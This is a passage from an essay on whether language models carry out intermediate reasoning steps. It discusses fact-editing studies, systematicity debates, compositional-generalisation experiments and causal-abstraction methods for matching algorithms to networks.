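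W′ = W + Λ(C<sup>−1</sup>k<sub>*</sub>)<sup>T</sup>,

where C records how keys vary in ordinary text and Λ is proportional to the required change in the value. It follows that another key, k, receives this share of the edit:

(k<sub>*</sub> · C<sup>−1</sup>k) / (k<sub>*</sub> · C<sup>−1</sup>k<sub>*</sub>).

In the simplest case, C has no effect and the share depends only on how much the two keys overlap. Suppose the average key for the Eiffel Tower is (3, 4). If its key in a new sentence is (3, 3), that sentence receives (9 + 12) / (9 + 16) = 84% of the edit. A different landmark with the key (4, −2) receives only 16%. An edit can therefore reach many contexts without an identical pattern in each, and this part of Budding's reply seems right.

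Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in the larger GPT-J. For paraphrases of the edited statement, the share of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the old one rose from 24.7% to 96.4% in GPT-2 XL and from 18.6% to 99.1% in GPT-J. They also tested similar subjects for which the old answer was still true. The share of cases in which the old answer was more probable fell only from 78.1% to 75.4% in GPT-2 XL and from 83.0% to 78.9% in GPT-J.

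The edit carried over to paraphrases less completely when measured by the probabilities themselves. In GPT-2 XL, it raised the new answer's probability relative to the old one's by an average of 102.7 percentage points for the edited statement and 67.7 for paraphrases, about two-thirds as much. In GPT-J, the effect on paraphrases was about three-quarters as large as the effect on the edited statement.

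Some edits affected more than paraphrases of the edited fact. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's area of work, GPT-2 XL wrote that he often collaborated with "a fellow physician". In Budding's account, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin describes passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. She concludes that the edited perceptron functions as a kind of causal common factor, but she calls the evidence preliminary and notes that the edit's effects spread imperfectly.

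This evidence counts against a model that stores every sentence separately, but not against one that stores every *fact* separately. The paraphrases keep the subject's exact name, so a table with one entry for the Eiffel Tower's city would pass the same test. In Evans's terms, this is like showing that one state underlies a speaker's understanding of "Fa" whether it is spoken loudly or whispered. The structured theories predict that the state for *a* also underlies the speaker's understanding of "Ga". Meng and colleagues also found that edits work in only one direction. Editing the city the model gives for the Space Needle does not change the famous landmark it gives for Seattle, which takes another edit.

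### Edits that work in the wrong place

If an edit works by rewriting the model's own record of a fact, it should work best where that record is. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Across 652 facts in GPT-J, they correlated the effect of restoring a layer's activations with the success of editing that layer. The correlation was −0.13 in layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and near zero in most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the restoration results raised this to only 94.8%.

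Part of the reason may be that ROME rarely failed. Its average score was above 96% in every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for the restoration results to predict. But they also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact, and other editing methods. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and the restoration results still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

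Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a fact and some of them happen to do so. An edit in layer 6 might override information the model normally adds in layer 16. A successful edit would then show that later layers can use the new fact from layer 6, not that the old one came from there. The spread to paraphrases might likewise be a property of the record the researchers inserted, not of the one the model had learned.

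*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) supports this worry. It reports that edits made with ROME and a related method, MEMIT, depend on "overattention", excess attention that stops the original facts from surfacing. Edits to unrelated facts rely on the same positions in the weights, and ROME becomes less effective when researchers block those positions. If so, the edits share something more like the pipe in Davies's nutrient case than like a state that represents the Eiffel Tower.

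*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) restores an edited model's original answers by putting extra text before the question, without changing any weights. The added text reduced the edit's contribution to the activations by 82% in GPT2-XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. The original answer also regained support in the later layers. The edited model therefore seems to contain both the old fact and the new one.

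### Questions that depend on the edited fact

A harder test is whether an edit also changes the answers to questions that depend on the fact. If the model used one record of the Eiffel Tower's city to answer every question, changing that city to Rome should also make the model place the tower in Italy. Often this doesn't happen. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used the editing method ROME on GPT-2 XL. The model then answered 61.5% of direct questions about the edited facts correctly, but only 12.5% of questions that took two to four steps. They also compared a two-step question with the matching one-step question and found components in the middle and late layers that were active only in the two-step case.

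One explanation is that the new information arrives too late for the layers that would have used it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) calls this "hopping too late". Writing the same fact into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, but only to about 32%.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) looked more closely at what the edit leaves unchanged. It trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on new facts, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time. Before the training, they knew 86–91% of the facts needed for the second step, such as who Japan's head of state is. But they correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that combined the two, compared with 51–54% when the same two-step chains used the original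 facts.

In one of the models, Shi compared the activation at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of [this person]" with the activations for the old and new countries. In layer 24 of 28, it was closer to the activation for the new country in only 38% of cases. Shi then replaced it with the unedited model's activation for the new country, taken from a sentence like "This is about Japan." This raised accuracy from 21–28% to between 35% and 55%, depending on the model and the method of editing. Accuracy was at most 20% when Shi inserted the activation for the old country or an unrelated one.

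When an edit fails to spread, that doesn't show that the original model had separate states for the direct question and the dependent one. The training may have taught the model to say "Japan" without changing the state that the second step uses. Shi's replacement is better evidence for a shared state than the Eiffel Tower edit, because an activation from one sentence worked in questions about many different people. But it shows only that such a state is sufficient, not that the model normally produces the same one in every case.

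Shi's results also cover edits to the *last* step, which is like changing the capital of Texas to Houston and then asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. After ordinary training on the new fact, the models answered correctly 81–89% of the time. We would expect this from a shared internal state for Texas, but the answer is also the word that the training taught the models to say. When the edited models got the other kind of question wrong, 25–56% of their errors were just the newly learned word. A researcher should therefore also ask for the capital of the state containing Oakland, because a model that answers "Houston" there too has learned to repeat a word.

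We can check the logic of the test on networks whose design is known. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained small transformers on made-up facts and gave some of them a memory that several layers could read. Niu then edited single facts and checked the matching two-step answers, counting only questions that the network had answered correctly before the edit. After a successful edit, these answers changed as predicted in 71–96% of cases in the transformers with a shared memory, 4–30% in looped transformers, which reuse the same layers but had no memory, and 0–3% in ordinary transformers. The ordinary transformers may have stored the fact a second time for two-step questions, or memorised the two-step answers whole. These percentages don't tell us what to expect from large language models, but they show that a shared store can greatly affect how far an edit spreads.

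The table shows the expected effects of an edit if one state serves all the questions about a fact and if each question has its own state.

| Edit and later question | One shared state | Many separate states | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower moved to Rome; its city, in other words | Rome | Paris | A table with one entry per fact also gives "Rome" |
| Eiffel Tower moved to Rome; its country | Italy | France | The edit may have left the original state in use |
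| Eiffel Tower moved to Rome; the Louvre's city | Paris | Paris | "Rome" may mean that the edit was too broad |
| Capital of Texas changed to Houston; capital of the state containing Dallas | Houston | Austin | The model may only be repeating a new word |
| Capital of Texas changed to Houston; capital of the state containing Oakland | Sacramento | Sacramento | "Houston" shows that the Dallas result is unreliable |

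### How much overlap makes one state

If the model's internal states for Texas are similar but not identical in questions about Dallas and Houston, we can decide whether to count them as one by measuring how well a change carries over from one case to the other. The coffee example shows why we can't use the distance between the states instead. Suppose we use only questions about Dallas to find a change that turns Texas into California, and then apply it to the question about Houston. If it moves the model's scores 8 points towards "Sacramento", while a change found from questions about Houston moves them 10 points, the carry-over is 0.8.

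A lookup table has a carry-over of 0, and a program that uses one symbol for Texas has a carry-over of 1. Most networks probably fall in between. Treating carry-over as a matter of degree answers Schröder's objection, because a network with a carry-over of 0.8 is no longer in the same class as a lookup table, even if it doesn't fully meet Davies's condition.

There is no natural cut-off for carry-over, but two comparisons help. Carry-over between two wordings of the same question about Dallas gives a realistic maximum, and carry-over from Dallas to cities in other states gives a baseline. If carry-over is 0.9 between wordings, 0.8 between Texan cities and 0.1 to cities elsewhere, it is reasonable to describe the model as having one internal state for Texas that varies slightly. If carry-over between Texan cities is only 0.3, the model mostly handles each city separately.

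An average can hide differences between cities. Suppose the average carry-over from Dallas to twenty other Texan cities is 0.5. Each city might have a carry-over of 0.5, which would suggest that they all draw partly on a shared state and partly on something of their own. Or ten cities might have a carry-over of 1 and the other ten 0, in which case the internal state representing Texas that the model uses for Dallas serves only half of them. Researchers should therefore report the carry-over for each city and say which cities their claim covers. Davies was right that a claim about one shared state may be only approximately correct, but we can measure how accurate it is and find the exceptions, which may be cities whose capitals the model has memorised.

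## Testing whether the ability extends to new combinations

Carry-over measures how many known cases use the same internal state. A model that uses a rule should also be able to answer questions that combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, if Houston appeared in training only in questions about capitals, the model should still be able to name the governor of Houston's state. Evans's learner, who works out ninety sentences from ten, passes a test of this kind.

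Philosophers call abilities systematic when they come in related groups like this. Davies's causal systematicity concerns the mechanism behind the cases rather than which abilities go together.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used systematicity to attack connectionism, the view that the mind works as a network of simple connected units. Their argument has four premises:

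1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbols with reusable parts explain this. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, and each part means the same in both, then whoever can form one thought can form the other.
3. A network without such parts does not explain it. It can have a unit for "John loves the girl" and none for "the girl loves John", so it would be an accident that people can think both.
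4. A network can be built to have reusable parts, but then it merely implements a symbol system, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do.

They conclude that a network may implement the mind, but that the mind is not a network at the level of thought.

The first premise is about combinations rather than vocabulary. Someone can know the word "cat" without knowing what a deciduous conifer is, so a fair test has to use parts that the system already knows.

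Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same argument about inference, which is more directly relevant to reasoning steps. They say that anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". A network could easily make the first inference but not the second. It could even infer P only from premises with an odd number of parts.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because reusable parts make systematicity possible but don't guarantee it. A programmer can write a symbol-processing program with a rule for "John loves the girl" and no rule for "The girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore have to add that the mind's rules apply to every thought of the same form. Connectionists can similarly add that training produces networks whose parts work in every position, though only experiments can show whether it does.

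### Two roles in four numbers

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered the third premise with a way to give a network reusable parts. He represented each thing by one list of numbers and each role by another. To put a thing in a role, the network multiplies every number in the thing's list by every number in the role's list, which gives their *tensor product*. It then adds together the tensor products for all the roles.

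Suppose John is (1, 2) and the girl is (3, 1), while the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of beloved is (1, −1).

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| The girl as beloved | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| "John loves the girl" (the sum) | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| "The girl loves John" | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The network can recover the lover and the beloved from the sum. The average of each row gives the lover. For "John loves the girl", the averages are (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the values that represent John. Half the difference within each row gives the beloved, (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the values that represent the girl. The same two operations work for "The girl loves John" and for any other pair.

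Fodor and Pylyshyn had rejected a cruder proposal, in which a network has one feature for John as lover and an unrelated feature for John as beloved. They objected that a network could then have either feature without the other. Smolensky's scheme avoids this problem because it builds both from the same vector, (1, 2).

### Whether the parts do any work

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. In the written sentence "John loves the girl", the word "John" is on the page and can affect what happens next. But the numbers for John, 1 and 2, are not stored as a separate part of 4, −2, 3 and 1. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that absent parts cannot cause anything, so they cannot explain why two abilities go together. They also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, when he needed to explain why minds have to be.

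The first objection is too quick, because a later layer can respond to a quantity that no single unit stores, as with the coffee patterns. Here that quantity is the average of each row. We can test whether a later layer responds to it by changing the averages. Suppose Bill is (2, 5). To make Bill the lover instead of John, we add 1 to both numbers in the first row and 3 to both in the second, which gives 5, −1 and 6, 4. The beloved is still (3, 1). If the network now answers "Bill" when we ask who loves the girl, and its answer about who is loved stays the same, then the part for the lover causally affects the network's answer. If no later layer uses the averages, the part exists only in our description of the network, and Fodor and McLaughlin are right about that network.

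Their second objection stands, because nothing forces a network to use tensor products. Few people changed their minds in the years that followed. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) could name no major supporter of the symbolic view who had conceded in print that a network had met the challenge.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agreed that networks implement something at a higher level but argued that they still matter to psychology, because hardware limits which algorithms a mind can use. By one estimate, the brain can take only about 100 sequential steps in under a second. Adding 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 by repeatedly moving 1 from the second number to the first would take a million steps, but most people can do the sum in less than a second, so they must use another method. Language models have a similar limit, because the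 number of layers restricts how many sequential steps a model can take before it produces a token.

If a model goes from Dallas to Austin by implementing a symbol system that has a step through Texas, it implements that step. The fourth premise is therefore not an objection to a claim about the model's reasoning.

### What each side would count as success

Fodor and Pylyshyn's strict standard requires a network to handle every combination of the parts it knows, and requires its design to explain why it has no gaps. Most connectionists would settle for a network that learns from examples to handle new combinations, using parts that its later processing also uses. They can accept some lapses, since people have them too.

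Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 experiment in which Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many randomly generated miniature languages, so that it learned to infer the rules of a new one from a few examples. It followed new instructions as accurately as people did and made similar mistakes. Critics replied that it failed on trivial variations, such as instructions with more repetitions than appeared in its training data. Millière and Buckner think the dispute depends on whether the goal is to model an ideal symbol system or actual human performance.

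A claim about one reasoning step can avoid this dispute if it specifies which combinations it covers. For example, we can test the claim that the model can find the governor for any city whose state it knows. One failure doesn't make this claim worthless if we can say where the failures occur.

### How to hold out combinations

We train a network on some combinations and test it on others, making sure that it has learned all the parts. We then compare its score with what a system could achieve by memorisation alone.

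Suppose we take 200 cities and ask for the capital and the governor of the state each city is in, which makes 400 questions. We leave some of these questions out of training, including the one that asks for the governor of the state Dallas is in. A lookup table has no entry for the held-out questions and has to guess, but some guesses can be right. If 15% of the held-out questions ask for the governor of a Texan city's state, a system that always names the governor of Texas gets 15% right.

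A more sophisticated memoriser copies the answer to the most similar question it has stored. If it has stored the governor for Houston, it may copy that answer for Dallas and be right. To rule this out, we can leave the governor question for *every* Texan city out of training and teach the network separately who governs Texas. The network then has no other Texan city's answer to copy, so it has to combine the fact that Dallas is in Texas with what it learned about who governs Texas.

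The easier of the two tests uses new pairings of *practised* facts, which the network has already combined with other facts in training. The harder test uses pairings of *reserved* facts, which the network has learned only individually.

Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar sentence patterns, but fail almost completely on new patterns, such as a longer chain of prepositional phrases. Later work traced part of this failure to quirks of the test, and the transformers did better when researchers removed those quirks.

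Nobody can be sure which combinations appeared in a commercial language model's training data, so most researchers who use this test train small networks from scratch on made-up material.

### Comparison without composition

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and on 273,600 two-step combinations of them, but kept 5% of the facts out of the combinations. A two-step question had the form "Barack's wife was born in", which requires knowing that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964.

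After about 14,000 training steps, the network scored over 99% on its training data but had never scored above 9.2% on new pairings of practised facts. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as long, and its score on these new pairings rose to almost 100%. This late improvement is another case of grokking. But the network scored zero on pairings of reserved facts, even after 2 million steps.

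They attribute the late success to the two-step method needing less storage. A network that memorises everything has to store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 combinations, or 313,600 facts in total. A network that takes two steps needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. Their training procedure favours the solution that stores less in the long run. Consistent with this, the network generalised sooner when its training data contained more combinations for each single fact.

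The network needs two copies of a fact because its layers work in sequence. The lower layers find Michelle and the upper layers look up her year of birth, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used as a second step. No training question used the reserved facts as a second step, so training didn't lead the network to store them in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the intermediate result appeared in the middle of the network for reserved facts. A probe would have found "Michelle" there, even though the network never got the answer right.

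The network did better at comparison, such as determining which of two entities was older. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each and reserved 10% of the facts. After long training, the network could also compare entities using the reserved facts. It looked up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

### What changed in 2026

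In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers that succeeded on reserved facts, where ordinary transformers had scored zero. They used a world of the same size, with 40,000 facts. A network that ran its four layers once failed on the reserved facts, but it succeeded when it ran them twice, after about 7,000 passes through the data. With four loops, it needed about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two loops of four layers, still scored zero. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, because a looped network can use one copy of a fact for both steps.

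In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) then showed that an ordinary transformer can succeed too. They used a smaller world of 200 entities and changed only the training data. They added a second format for each individual fact, with a placeholder in front that moved the fact to the position where the second step of a two-step question occurs. The reserved facts never appeared in combinations during training, but the network eventually answered all the questions that combined them.

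They also removed parts of this training to see which were necessary:

- When only the reserved facts had the extra format, the network failed on them.
- When all the practised facts but only some of the reserved ones had it, the network partly succeeded.
- When the training data contained no two-step questions, the network could not combine even practised facts.

The first of these results suggests that a second copy of a fact is not enough, and that the network also has to process it in the same way as the facts it has practised with. More generally, a score of zero on this test doesn't show that the architecture can't perform the step, because the score may reflect how the training data presented the facts.

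A network can also pass this test without taking the intermediate step. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers and gave one of them extra questions in which each reserved fact served as the second step. This network learned to answer new pairings of reserved facts accurately. The researchers then read its middle layers with the logit lens, which treats an activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the words it makes most likely. The correct intermediate entity did not appear, and they call this "fake" grokking.

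The network might have represented the entity in a form the lens cannot read, but another result supports the researchers' conclusion. When they taught the network 2,000 new facts, it learned them individually but could not combine them with old ones. Networks in which the intermediate entity did appear could immediately use a new fact as the first step but not as the second, so they had not learned a fully general rule for combining facts.

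### Tracing variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tested whether a transformer could follow chains of assignments in short programs. For example, in a program with the lines a = 7, b = a, c = 4 and d = b, the value of d is 7, because d leads to b, b to a, and a to 7. Each program had 16 assignments, some of them irrelevant, and a question that required following a chain of one to four steps. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs and tested it on 49,000 others.

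At first, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, and much later to over 99.9%.

In the middle phase, the network mostly answered with the number on the first or second line. This works in the example above, where the first line contains the 7, but it would fail if c = 4 came first. Longer chains tended to begin near the top in the experiment, so the network got more than half of the unfamiliar programs right without tracing anything. There are far too many possible programs to memorise, but that does not rule out this heuristic.

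The final network did learn to trace. At the tokens along a chain, one set of directions in the activations carried the number and another carried the variable's name. When Wu and colleagues replaced only the number's part with that from another program, the intervention succeeded 92% of the time. Replacing only the name's part succeeded 87% of the time. Though these parts are not necessarily tensor products, they are mixed into one activation and still have causal effects, which Fodor and McLaughlin thought impossible.

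But the network also kept its old heuristic. When the answer was on the first line, it usually copied the number straight from there to the end. It therefore reached 99.9% accuracy using two procedures, only one of which followed the chain. The test programs were also drawn at random from the same source as the training programs, so they included no chains longer than four steps. The high score shows that the network can handle new programs of the kind it was trained on.

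### Arithmetic in a shuffled order

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested longer chains in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on arithmetic problems of up to five steps, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, and had it give only the final value. They kept the numbers small by working modulo 23, where 22 is followed by 0. They also removed test problems whose earlier steps matched those of a training problem, since the transformer could have memorised the intermediate results.

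When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the network solved every problem of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems, and nearly 90% of seven-step problems. Interventions showed that it computed each result and used it in the next step.

Lin and colleagues then trained a network on the same kind of problems with the equations shuffled. It solved only about 40% of five-step problems, and its accuracy fell as more variables came after a minus sign. With the equations in their original order, it solved 92% of five-step problems with no such variables, 20% with one, and 3% with four.

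If a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, we can find c by ignoring the variables and combining the numbers with the signs in front of them, which gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If we change the second equation to b = 3 − a, the correct value of c is 4 + 3 − 8 = −1, or 22 modulo 23, but the shortcut gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15. On a test without subtracted variables, a model using this shortcut would have appeared to be doing step-by-step arithmetic.

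The paper's title is too sweeping, because the network trained on ordered problems did work in steps. But its rule was narrower than it might seem, because each equation used the result of the one before, so the network never had to work out which variable was which.

Commercial models from 2024 had the same weakness. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables. If the number of steps were the limit, it should have done worse on the nine-step problems. These results may not hold for current models.

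### When people fail the test

Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026). In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder because it isn't on the stove, and 79% of people said so. When the problem was about stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% of people said it gets colder.

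People were right in 71% of cases overall. Some models did better, including GPT-5.2 with 87%, but many made the same mistakes as people. Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors, because in a second group of 70 people, those who got a problem wrong had almost four times the odds of getting it wrong again when it came back.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. Inside the models, they found some attention heads (parts of the attention mechanism) that responded to the relation in a problem, such as "north of", and others that responded to its content, such as a painting. Removing the content heads reduced the similarity between the models' answers and people's more than removing the relation heads did. The models therefore contained abstract representations, but their resemblance to people did not come mainly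 from these.

Most of these people failed on new content even though they can reason, so such a failure does not show that a system cannot reason. Studdiford and Lupyan note that people can step back and recognise such a mistake. Someone can have an ability and not use it, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the step.

The result also challenges Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that people draw all inferences of the same form, though not their claim about thoughts. The people who answered wrongly about the stew could presumably still think that it was getting colder. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that behaviour always depends on more than a person's ability to reason, including memory and attention.

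People also probably understood the two problems differently. When over 99% of people give the same "wrong" answer, they probably share an assumption. People seldom turn on a stove next to a stew unless they mean to heat it, so readers may have assumed that the stew would go on the stove. We could check this by adding that Ali leaves the stew on the table. If people and models then answer correctly, they had understood the original story differently and had not failed to apply the rule.

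## Matching an algorithm to the network without a trivial mapping

The algorithm "add *a* and *b*, then add *c*" is about sums, but a network contains only activations. To say that the network runs this algorithm, we need a mapping from its activations to those sums. If we can choose any mapping, almost any network counts as running almost any algorithm. Philosophers discovered a version of this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

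### A rock that runs every program

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock runs every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it. Putnam's example automaton alternates between two states, A and B.

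A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. We can divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals and name the rock's states in each interval, from s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>7</sub>. If we map s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>, s<sub>5</sub> and s<sub>7</sub> to A, and the other three to B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, the same sequence as an automaton that alternates between A and B. For any other automaton that takes no input, a different mapping makes the rock's states match that automaton's sequence. John Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs the word processor WordStar.

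If Putnam and Searle were right, every language model would go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and so would the rock. We would therefore learn nothing about the model from the claim that it does.

### Unmade inputs and separate parts

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened to the rock in those seven minutes. To run the automaton, a system must go to B whenever it is in A, however it got there. It must also follow the rules that never applied during this run. If the automaton has a rule that C leads to D, the system would have to go to D if it were in C. Putnam's mapping doesn't even specify which state of the rock is C.

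Chalmers then shows that this demand is easy to meet. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a separate sequence, so we can map one sequence to the automaton's run from A and another to its run from C. With mappings like this, the system runs every automaton that takes no inputs.

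A trivial mapping is harder to construct for an automaton with inputs, because a clock ignores its inputs. But it is still possible if the system also keeps a record of its inputs. Consider a device that outputs 0 for every number it receives, and a program that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and an input record to the device, we can map each possible record to the state that the prime-testing program would be in after those inputs. By this standard the device tests for primes, although we did all the arithmetic when we constructed the mapping.

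Chalmers therefore adds a second requirement. The states of most interesting programs have several parts, such as the variables *a*, *b* and *c*. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the system, and the program's rules must hold for every combination of the parts' values, including combinations that no run has produced. Keeping a record of inputs in each region doesn't meet this requirement, because the rules usually make a part's next value depend on the other parts, and a region that just adds the latest input to its own record changes independently of the other regions.

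A contrived system could still pass by copying the contents of every region into every other region at each step. With three regions, it would triple in size each time and be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks this system should not count either, but leaves open which further condition would exclude it.

He also worries that requiring separate regions is too strict, since an ordinary computer with virtual memory may keep one variable in different places at different times. This worry is more serious for neural networks because a single activation can mix several variables, as it did in the network that traced chains of assignments.

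In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejects Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done under other conditions. They mainly disagree about whether running a program is enough to have a mind. Chalmers mentions the worry that blocking a connection a system isn't currently using seems unlikely to change its conscious experience. But a claim about a reasoning step is partly about what the model would answer if the intermediate result were different, so it has to cover cases that did not occur.

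### Causal abstraction and the interchange test

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a more precise version of Chalmers's account. In their view, a system implements an algorithm when the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the system, meaning that changing a variable in the algorithm has effects that match those of changing the corresponding part of the system.

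Let L be the network and H the algorithm. One function, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every change *i* that the translation covers,

τ(L after change *i*) = H after change ω(*i*).

We can change the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the change and run the algorithm. Both methods must give the same result.

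Researchers usually test this by patching, and call each patch an *interchange intervention*. Suppose someone claims that a network that adds three numbers first computes *a* + *b*, holds the result in a particular internal state, and then adds *c*. We run the network on 3 + 5 + 2 (the source) and save that state, which should represent 8. We then run the network on 1 + 2 + 4 (the base) and replace its state, which should represent 3, with the saved one. If the claim is right, the network should now answer 8 + 4 = 12, which isn't the correct answer to either sum.

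Other answers would suggest that the state carries something else:

| What the replaced state carries | Answer with source 3 + 5 + 2 | Answer with source 3 + 5 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 7 | 7 |
| Only *a* | 9 | 9 |
| Only *b* | 10 | 10 |
| *b* + *c* | 8 | 13 |
| The final sum | 10 | 15 |

With the first source, an answer of 10 could mean that the state carries either *b* or the final sum. The second source distinguishes between these possibilities.

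Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). For N pairs, each with a base x<sub>n</sub> and a source x′<sub>n</sub>,

IIA = (1/N) Σ<sub>n</sub> 1[network(x<sub>n</sub>, x′<sub>n</sub>) = algorithm(x<sub>n</sub>, x′<sub>n</sub>)],

where both answers are those after the swap, and 1[…] is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not. If the network gives the algorithm's answer for 184 of 200 pairs, the IIA is 0.92.

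A state that has no effect on the answer can still have an IIA above zero. If we draw single digits at random, *a* + *b* is the same in the base and the source for 6.7% of pairs, and for those pairs the swap should not change the answer. In a task with yes-or-no answers, a state with no effect can easily score 0.5. An IIA is therefore informative only when we compare it with the score of a state that has no effect.

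### A by-product that passes the test

So far we have assumed that we know where the network stores *a* + *b*. But the information may be spread over many numbers, so researchers look for an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts an activation into a new list of numbers. They swap one or more numbers in the new list and convert the list back into an activation. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's, which is the same result that would confirm the claim.

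Even a very simple map can produce that result when the claim is false. Geiger and colleagues give an example with logic gates where a change of variables turns a circuit that computes its answer directly into one that computes it from two intermediate results. We can do the same with sums. Suppose one layer of a network computes two numbers directly from the inputs, *s* = *a* + *b* and *t* = *a* + *b* + *c*, and the network gives *t* as its answer. No later layer uses *s*, so *s* only accompanies the answer.

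The activation (*s*, *t*) is (3, 7) for 1 + 2 + 4 and (8, 10) for 3 + 5 + 2. If we replace only *s* in the first activation with its value from the second, we get (8, 7), and the network still outputs 7. We can also describe the same activation by *p* = *s* and *q* = *t* − *s*. For 1 + 2 + 4, *p* is 3 and *q* is 4. If we replace *p* with 8, keep *q* at 4 and translate back, we get *s* = 8 and *t* = *p* + *q* = 12, and the network outputs 12.

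This map gives an IIA of 1 on every possible set of sums, even though *s* contributes nothing to the answer. Because we held *q* fixed, changing *s* also changed *t*, so we overwrote the answer ourselves.

### Why an unrestricted map can match anything

If we allow more complicated maps, the problem becomes completely general. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted alignment maps, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

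1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
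5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption resembles Chalmers's input record. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost surely satisfy it before training, if we ignore rounding.

The proof constructs the map in two stages. First, it translates each naturally occurring activation into a list of code numbers, each of which is enough to identify the whole input. There are always enough real numbers to do this because the inputs are countable. Suppose the activation for 1 + 2 + 4 becomes (0.17, 0.62) and the one for 3 + 5 + 2 becomes (0.35, 0.88). Since 0.35 identifies the input 3 + 5 + 2, we can use it to find that *a* + *b* is 8.

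Swapping the first number gives (0.35, 0.62), a combination that no input produces, so the map can translate it back into any activation that isn't already taken. In the second stage, we compute the algorithm's answer for this combination, which is 12, and choose an activation that makes the network output 12. Under the third assumption, at least one such activation exists, and Sutter and colleagues show that there are infinitely many, so an unused one is always available.

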